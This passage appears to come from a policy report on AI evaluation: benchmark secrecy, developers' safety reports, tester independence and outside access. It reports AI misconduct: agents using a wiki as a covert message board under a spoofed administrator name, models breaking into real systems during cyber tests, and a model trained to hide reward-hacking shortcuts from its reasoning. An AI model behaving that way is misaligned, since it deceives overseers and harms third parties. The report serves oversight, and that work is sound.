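*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested that conclusion directly. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better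 on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group, though this difference was not significant either.

So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit on its main measure. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their data were compatible with anything from a slight decrease to more than a doubling. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give most beginners the skills of a virologist. It provides little evidence about the far more capable models of December 2026.

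A regulator relying on the written tests would have somewhat overestimated the danger, but using the trial today may lead it to underestimate the danger. Laboratory trials measure something closer to the harm people fear, but they take months, and developers release new models faster than that.

For now, a law can sensibly require developers to test for named dangers, document their methods and report the results truthfully, since none of these requirements depends on a single score remaining meaningful. The science cannot yet support a fixed passing score. The international network of government testing institutes does not address passing scores in its July guidance on evaluations, which excludes both the interpretation of results and red-teaming (NAAIMES, 2026).

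### Secret tests and public ones

Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, and it stops dangerous details from spreading. A good test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons may need to contain part of a recipe, and the NSA classifies its benchmarking of hacking skills. But Thurnherr and colleagues caution against exaggerating how much has to be secret. Many biology tests cover ordinary laboratory methods, and people without a security clearance can write them.

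The case for openness is that outsiders can find mistakes that test writers make. If a secret answer key is wrong, a model may fail for giving correct answers, and its developer can't show why. MLCommons has gained from being open about its methods. The team that built the 2024 trial version of its benchmark published a list of problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than a hundred researchers and engineers then worked on those problems for AILuminate, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) turned the growing list into a way of scoring other benchmarks.

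AILuminate's two sets of prompts, one for practice and one kept secret for the official test, are a good compromise. MLCommons draws both at random from the same pool, so a model that does much better on the practice set has probably trained on it. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve to swap into the official test if it suspects that the secret ones have leaked.

Test prompts can leak when they are used. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the prompts there, and the developer could keep a copy. MLCommons tests some systems this way. Running the model on the tester's own computers would prevent this kind of leak, but developers are reluctant to hand over a valuable model. The alternatives are a contract that forbids the developer to keep the prompts, which is hard to enforce, or new prompts for each major release, which are expensive.

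Testers who keep their questions secret from developers could still let an outside reviewer with no stake in the result check the questions and a sample of the judges' verdicts. The reviewer would then publish the error rate without the questions. Testers could also release old questions once they have replaced them, except those that would help someone build a weapon. Developers could then challenge a faulty test, though they would have to trust the reviewer about the questions that stay secret.

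## Whether developers' own safety reports can be trusted

Even a good test helps the public only if someone reports the result honestly, and for most frontier models the developer does the reporting. Its report can mislead in four ways: leaving out results, relying on tests run under conditions that make the model look better, drawing conclusions the results don't support, and stating falsehoods.

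There is little evidence that developers lie in their safety reports, though people who distrust them often suspect it. There is much better evidence that they omit information and draw unsupported conclusions. These problems need different remedies, because a ban on lying would not stop a company from reporting selectively, and full disclosure would not fix a bad argument.

### What the known cases show

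OpenAI appears to have left out an important incident. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes how the company's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working together on tasks. They made some edits under a name that looked like the administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. The public learned of this around the start of September 2026, although OpenAI had apparently known for many months.

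Companies also leave things out by accident. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cyber tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, using AI agents because it wanted to publish quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran a first pass over roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were picked out, and found no further case of similar severity.

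Anthropic's first report omitted the fourth incident. The company discovered the omission because an outsider was about to read the files, and its second search relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding the incident.

Test conditions that flatter a model are easier to find in advertising than in safety reports. Z.ai, for example, chose the benchmarks on which it compared GLM-5.2 with American rivals. In a test of dangerous skills, by contrast, a developer that wants to release a model benefits if the model looks weak, and it could achieve this by allowing few attempts or withholding useful tools.

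METR (2026) found a milder version of this problem in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of Claude Opus 4.6 to help judge whether the model could automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, but did not accuse Anthropic of rigging the survey.

METR's main complaint was that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own test results. A reader who simply trusted Anthropic would have reached the right conclusion for poor reasons, and the same reasoning could easily go wrong with a stronger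 model.

Anthropic drew another doubtful conclusion in a letter to Congress, where it blamed the break-ins on "the misconfiguration" of the tests and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked what they found there. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later backed away from this account and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the letter better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a fuller explanation, attributing the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

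METR caught one small factual error. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in the February survey as a "no". After Anthropic indicated how it would revise the report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no further objection to how the company presented its evidence. In March, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic generally represented its evidence clearly in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

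None of this looks like lying, but METR might not notice a lie. In its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee) and ran only a few tests itself. A reviewer in that position can spot a bad inference from a score much more easily than an invented score.

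### What the indexes measure

Individual cases can't show how common these problems are, so several groups have compared companies systematically. But these comparisons mostly measure how much a company discloses.

The best-known comparison of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. The institute is a non-profit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a voluntary company survey. The table gives the overall results and the grades in three of the six areas.

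| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
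| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

All nine companies did better on information sharing than on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling far more capable systems. Anthropic has the widest gap between the two grades. The reviewers evidently thought it disclosed a good deal about its safety work, but that the work itself was inadequate.

A low grade is harder to interpret, because a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would look much like one that hardly tests at all. Mistral's F means that seven experts saw little sign of good practice, but it does not show that Mistral's models are more dangerous than Anthropic's. They may well be less dangerous, since weaker models can do less harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a model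 performs. The grades are also expert opinions, so small differences, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba, mean nothing.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interprets this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have built a replacement. Amodei defends Anthropic's changes as necessary for flexibility. A company that openly rewrites a promise has not lied, but its safety framework is then a poor guide to what it will do when keeping the promise becomes expensive.

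Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only what companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each recording whether a company has disclosed a particular fact about a topic such as its training data, computing power, risk testing or the use of its models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

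The fall in the average somewhat overstates the decline, because the researchers had added indicators and companies since the previous edition. Companies also earn points on this index for disclosing information, even if it is inaccurate or alarming. IBM scored well, but it does not build the models that worry people most.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders report about social effects such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. It draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models, 183 post-release evaluations, and interviews with developers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and the environment it had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more broadly and more rigorously. But only developers could give authoritative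 information on matters such as where their data came from, and the interviews suggested that they often gave such reporting low priority unless it helped sales or the law required it.

This is good evidence that developers omit information on those topics. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of what they do report, because the study compared what each side covered and did not rerun the developers' tests. It also doesn't show whether developers disclose as little about weapons and hacking, which they have more reason to test.

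A developer and an outsider rarely describe the same test, but Anthropic and the British institute both described the institute's testing of Mythos 5, Anthropic's model. The institute published its report on 4 August 2026. The model had attempted a capture-the-flag puzzle with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a detailed analysis of its own model's misconduct. But the institute had already reported the incident, so the agreement between the two accounts is little evidence of what Anthropic would have disclosed unprompted.

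### METR's October review

The fullest outside check of a developer's safety argument is of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. One section covers "misalignment in high-stakes settings", roughly the danger that a model with access to important systems works against the people it is supposed to serve. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from the misbehaviour it knows about is small, and that severe and pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely. It relies on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm from any remaining problems.

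Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised the rating because of the recent incidents in cyber tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

METR's assessment of this section appeared on 20 October as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one. They started before Anthropic announced its new programme for evaluators, so they lacked the access that METR's embedded team later received. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did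 neither. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its success in training the models to behave well. Their main reason is much less reassuring than strong safeguards would be. Anthropic could hope to improve safeguards along with its models, but a risk kept low by limited ability will rise as the models become more capable.

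They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism seems more serious, because readers can learn little from a finding of low risk if the methods might have produced the same finding when the risk was higher.

After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR's reviewers were more worried and thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because a published list of gaps in its monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it. The public version still gave too favourable an impression, which outsiders know because METR read the withheld examples. A company that has to keep such details secret could at least say whether they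 would make a reader more or less worried.

A second METR team had much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on the private version and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement matters because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

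METR says that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. When evidence is this unclear, two honest readers can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the developer acts on its own reading.

METR had reached a similar verdict a year earlier. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of such a report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), along with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both sets of reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR has therefore accepted Anthropic's risk rating in at least four reviews, with reservations each time. That record is encouraging, but it comes from a period when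 the models' limited abilities alone probably kept the risk low, and when Anthropic had little to lose by being honest. It can't show how candid the company would be about a model that was both dangerous and ready to sell.

Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to the company's internal Slack channels, documents and code. This gave the model wider access to the company's records than METR's October reviewers had. But Mythos 5 was one of the models whose trustworthiness was in question, so its opinion can do little to reassure anyone who doubts the report.

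### Findings published against a company's interest

Developers publish more bad news than they would if they routinely buried it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes an error in one of the company's own training runs. Google watches for models that take shortcuts to get a reward without properly doing the task, and it normally avoids penalising anything a model writes in its reasoning. In this run, it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning too.

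After training, the model openly discussed 61 per cent fewer shortcuts, partly because training had taught it not to mention them. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

An outsider would have had great difficulty discovering this error, and Google could have fixed it without telling anyone. The disclosure supports a policy Google already favoured, so it was less damaging than admitting that the policy was wrong. But it was also useful to rivals and embarrassing to Google, which are both good signs of candour.

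Google's error also shows that a developer can publish a misleading report in good faith if it relies on flawed measurements. Someone who had counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have reported a large improvement and believed it.

Anthropic made even more awkward admissions in its August report, disclosing that it had run 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had previously missed and that led it to revise a past risk rating for the worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists further disclosures, including that the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents use sensitive resources. He credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things when it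 did not have to.

These admissions make it unlikely that Google and Anthropic, at least, systematically conceal safety failures. They do not show that the reports are complete, since nobody outside the companies knows how many similar failures they have found but not disclosed. A careless reader may also conclude that Anthropic has more safety failures than a rival that publishes nothing. If customers and politicians draw the same conclusion, companies will learn to publish less.

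### Templates, penalties and whistleblowers

Some remedies would improve developers' reports without requiring outsiders to run tests. The simplest is a fixed template that would require a developer to list every safety test it ran on a model, including those it abandoned, and to give the exact model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place. The developer would also have to state whether training had rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Blank fields would show what a developer had left out, and readers could compare companies more easily.

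A modest precedent is the "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities and monitoring results were not misleading. Medicine has a stronger safeguard. Leading journals refuse to publish a clinical trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling patients, so researchers can't quietly drop a trial that went badly. AI developers could register their main safety tests before training ends, although they would need freedom to add tests when a model did something unexpected.

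A template would not stop a company from drawing a weak conclusion from complete data or entering false information. Penalties could help deter false entries, and California and the EU already have them, but California's are tiny for a company with billions in revenue. Securities law may be a greater deterrent now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, because investors can sue over material falsehoods and omissions in such a filing. But securities law protects investors from losing money, so it may not cover risks to the public that don't threaten the share price.

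Penalties can also discourage disclosure. Lawyers who fear a lawsuit may advise a company to say as little as possible, and they would delete voluntary admissions like Google's account of its training error. A sensible law would therefore combine penalties for false statements with a duty to disclose certain facts, and would protect companies that promptly correct honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic should not be fined for miscounting one survey answer and then correcting it.

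Whistleblowers can reveal deliberate omissions, because someone inside the company usually knows about them. Employees might have told a regulator about the German wiki months before the public heard of it, or about OpenAI's security before the Hugging Face break-in. California and the EU now give staff some way to report such concerns. But employees can report only what they have noticed. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the fourth cyber incident until August, so no whistleblower protection would have revealed it sooner.

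### Repeating the published results

The most direct way to check developers' reports for accuracy is for outsiders to repeat the reported tests many times. CAISI's check of two Z.ai benchmarks is a good but very small example. It covered one company, which had published the model's weights and so knew that anyone could check.

A proper programme would choose published results at random, from several developers and several releases, so that no company could predict which of its claims would be checked. Outsiders would first repeat each test with the developer's own settings. Some scores would still differ, because models vary from one run to the next. The direction of the differences would be more revealing than their size. If developers' scores for dangerous skills were sometimes higher than the outsiders' and sometimes lower, the cause would probably be chance. If the developers' scores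 were nearly always lower, developers would be making their models look safer than they are, intentionally or not.

The outsiders would then repeat the tests with more attempts and better tools. A large rise in the scores would show that the developer had tested too gently. To check for omissions, the outsiders could compare a random sample of the developer's internal test records with what it published.

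Conclusions are harder to replicate than scores, but a developer could state in advance what it expects to see if its judgement is right. If it rated the risk of misbehaviour "low", for example, it might predict that monitoring would find no more than a certain number of serious incidents in six months, and an outsider could later count them.

Little of this is possible today for closed models, because developers often change or retire a model soon after publishing its results. To make it possible, they would have to keep the tested version, the settings and a copy without safeguards available to checkers for at least a year or so.

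## Whether a tester paid by the developer can be independent

If a developer pays outsiders to check its claims, their hope of another contract gives them a reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it.

### What a harsh report costs

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this reason can be. A testing firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If it reports that a model is too dangerous to release, it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the developer will switch to another firm. Such a report therefore costs it an average of $3 million (60 per cent of $5 million). A lenient report costs nothing unless someone finds out that the firm played down the danger. If there is a 5 per cent chance of that, and the scandal would cost the firm $20 million, the average cost is $1 million, so the firm is on average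 $2 million better off being lenient.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Average cost of a harsh report | Average cost of a lenient report | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the tester and pays it | $3 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| The developer chooses the tester and a common fund pays it | $3 million | $1 million | Leniency |
| A public body assigns the tester at random and a common fund pays it | $0 | $1 million | Honesty |
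| The developer chooses and pays, but a regulator repeats one test in five | $3 million | $4.8 million | Honesty |

Pooling the money changes nothing by itself, because the firm still loses the work if the developer stops choosing it. When someone other than the developer assigns the tester, a harsh report no longer loses the firm a client, so even a small risk of exposure makes honesty more profitable than leniency. Re-checking makes leniency riskier instead. If the regulator repeats 20 per cent of tests and always spots a lenient report when it does, the firm's chance of getting caught rises from 5 to 24 per cent (20 per cent, plus 5 per cent of the remaining 80).

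A market in which developers choose their testers can produce lenient reports, even though few testers would make this calculation and some would give up any client rather than soften a report. This happens because lenient firms win contracts from strict ones and grow.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with this system at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, got a new arrangement with four changes, and the rest kept the old one.

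- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the 24,000 or so that other plants reported paying and enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

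Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80 per cent. The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely.

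Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The same should apply to AI, where people often defend a tester by pointing to the integrity of its staff. But because the researchers made the changes together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed. There is only weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

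The methods used in Gujarat are harder to apply to frontier AI than the lesson is. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms, so no auditor depended on pleasing one plant. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and a tester that was harsh on one would still need work from the others. Random assignment also works best when testers are interchangeable, and a specialist in biological weapons can't replace a specialist in deceptive models.

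Auditors in Gujarat also measured known pollutants against a legal limit. The risk that a model will deceive its developer has no comparable unit. METR and Anthropic had seen much of the same evidence but disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. Paying AI testers for accuracy would be difficult when nobody knows the correct answer.

Re-checks would have the same problem. The engineers in Gujarat typically returned within a couple of weeks and took the same measurements in the same places. An AI developer may have changed the model by then, and a second tester who gets a different result may have used better tools. In the invented example, if the regulator recognised only half of the lenient reports it re-checked, the average cost of leniency would fall from $4.8 million to $2.9 million, making leniency slightly profitable again.

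### Breast implants, aircraft and company accounts

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) spent years filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that PIP paid to assess its quality system, kept approving the system. TÜV gave notice of its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A German patient who sued TÜV argued that it could have found the fraud in PIP's delivery notes and invoices. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read a company's business records, unless they had evidence that something was wrong.

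TÜV said that PIP had deceived it too. Even if that is true, the case is a warning, because a body that competes for clients has little reason to make intrusive checks that the law doesn't require. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers. A contract for testing AI models could likewise give the tester the right to see records without requesting them in advance.

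The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to employees who were paid by Boeing but were supposed to represent the regulator. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of respondents in this role saw potential "undue pressure". Some 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

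Congress responded by letting the regulator approve the people who do this work and by banning interference with them. AI companies' embedded assessors are in a better position than Boeing's employees because another organisation pays them. But OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team, a power that Congress moved from Boeing to the regulator.

Finance offers more hope. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings, and Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an issuer could not withhold payment over a bad rating. This was sensible but limited, because the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency.

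Company auditors underwent a bigger reform after the Enron scandal. Clients still pay them, but since 2002 an American oversight board has been able to inspect their work and fine them, and the law restricts what other services they can sell to the companies they audit. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that admitted the board's inspectors with auditors in countries that kept them out. Those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial, but it suggests that auditors can become more independent while their clients still pay them, if someone competent checks their work.

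### Who pays the testers of AI models

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Its donors include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British institute. A small part of its income comes from its contract with the European AI Office. But METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and these would be expensive to replace. Barnes, who runs METR, says refusing fees is difficult because METR has to compete with AI companies for staff.

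Apollo Research generally charges the companies it evaluates the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, at least until a better system exists. Apollo doesn't accept fees that depend on the result, or grants or investments from companies it expects to evaluate. Any employee with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation.

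In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and that it had raised money from investors to build products. It says it is working on tools for monitoring AI agents and will first approach companies at the frontier of building or using such agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo could therefore sell tools to a developer whose models it evaluates. It would also have a commercial reason to find alarming behaviour, because such findings help sell monitoring tools. It has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first, which is a real safeguard if they use that power.

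Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the most awkward. The two companies announced in September that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it is less vulnerable than a small firm would be. But it also has ordinary business with Anthropic, as the largest user of the company's programming tool, Claude Code, and this gives it another reason to stay on good terms. The reforms after Enron were meant to limit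 this kind of tie.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that payment never depends on the results. Like an upfront fee for a credit rating, this means testers can't earn more from the current assessment by reporting a favorable result, but those who hope to be hired again may still have a reason to please OpenAI.

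### What the contracts control

The contract excerpts in the same OpenAI document are more worrying than the fees. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish research. "Confidential information" covered their own work for OpenAI and the terms of the agreement, so they could not freely explain what they had agreed to keep confidential. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the terms, and its newer agreements with embedded assessors are better. Brundage and colleagues found that testers nearly always worked under confidential contracts negotiated individually with developers.

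METR's experience shows that developers have influence even over testers they don't pay. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. By early 2026 it had better terms. In a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it studied the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start running without permission, and the companies had no right to approve the public report.

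The companies kept other kinds of control. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the pilot for any reason without the public knowing. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR's work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", which affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

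Leaving out claims that a tester can't defend is good practice, but a tester with a legal right of access might have investigated those claims further. The public would also benefit from comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises makes those conclusions easier to believe.

### Donors have leanings too

A tester funded by donations instead of client fees depends on its donors. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has supported several organisations in this small field. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* lists an early grant to Apollo under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Epoch AI's *Funders* reports that Epoch, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks, has received more than $34 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, most of it in one grant in October 2026.

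Donors who think AI could cause a catastrophe tend to support people who look for catastrophic risks. Testers who depend on these donors may neglect more ordinary harms, and a tester that kept finding that extreme risks were negligible might struggle to renew its grants. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which is some evidence against a crude bias toward finding danger. The choice of what to test is probably the larger problem, since most in-depth outside testing concerns weapons, hacking and loss of control.

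Some donors have also invested in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main backer, also invested in that round. METR lists both the fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. There is no sign that these donors have influenced METR's findings, but a rule against taking developers' money doesn't cover donations from their investors. Having many donors, as METR does, reduces the danger, and testers could also publish their large donors' known stakes in AI companies.

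### Comparing the remedies

A levy would make every developer contribute to a common fund, even if its last report was unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of testing. They also suggest payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer has less reason to care about a catastrophe that its policies exclude. They don't yet recommend any particular funding arrangement, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives work. As the invented example shows, a levy does little for independence if developers still choose who gets the money. If an industry body controlled the fund, it could favour lenient testers. FINRA has public governors and federal supervision to limit this danger.

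Having someone other than the developer choose the tester addresses the problem more directly. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study of auditing in nine industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, describes auditors chosen by the audited company as "lenient for re-selection". An auditor appointed by a public body also wants to be chosen again, but it has to impress the public body. The paper recommends that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public oversight. Because there are so few qualified testers, a public body should probably match them to developers by expertise and choose at random only when several are suitable.

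Rotation, which forces a company to change auditors every few years, limits how close the two can become. But Gujarat already barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and false reports were common anyway. Plants still chose their next auditor, so auditors still benefited from a reputation for leniency. In AI, rotation would also remove embedded teams just as they became useful, because they need months to learn how a developer works.

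Bans on shared financial interests cost little, and testers can adopt them without a new law. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, a tester's other business with a developer should also count as a conflict. But bans on financial interests don't cover social ties like those METR has disclosed. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict.

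Government re-checks have the second-best evidence behind them, after assignment, and they work even if the developer keeps paying the tester. The British institute, for instance, could repeat a random sample of private testers' work and publish how often it reached a different result. It would need the same access to the model that the first tester had. Re-checks of test scores could start soon. If the tester had instead judged whether a company's safeguards were adequate, an inspector could do little more than check whether the tester had looked at the right evidence and reasoned carefully.

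Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes in Gujarat reinforced one another. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for proper measurements. Higher pay does little without re-checks, because a plant can still bribe the auditor. Re-checks are less effective if auditors can still win clients by being lenient. For AI, the most promising combination is a compulsory levy, a public body that appoints the testers, and re-checks of a sample of their work. If only one change were possible, taking the choice of tester away from developers looks best, because it doesn't require agreement on the right answer to a test.

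None of the financial remedies would have changed METR's position in the 2026 pilot, because METR already took no fees. A tester that takes no fees still needs a legal right of access and a standard contract that lets it publish its conclusions without the developer's approval.

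## Whether outsiders can test well enough

Even a tester with no ties to the developer can miss a serious flaw. The developer may give the tester too little access or time, the flaw may be too rare to appear in a few thousand trials, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Levels of access

A tester trying to find out whether a model could break into a hospital's computer network may get only refusals from the public product. The tester then learns that the product turns away people who ask openly, but learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on customers' usage may prevent a tester from running enough trials.

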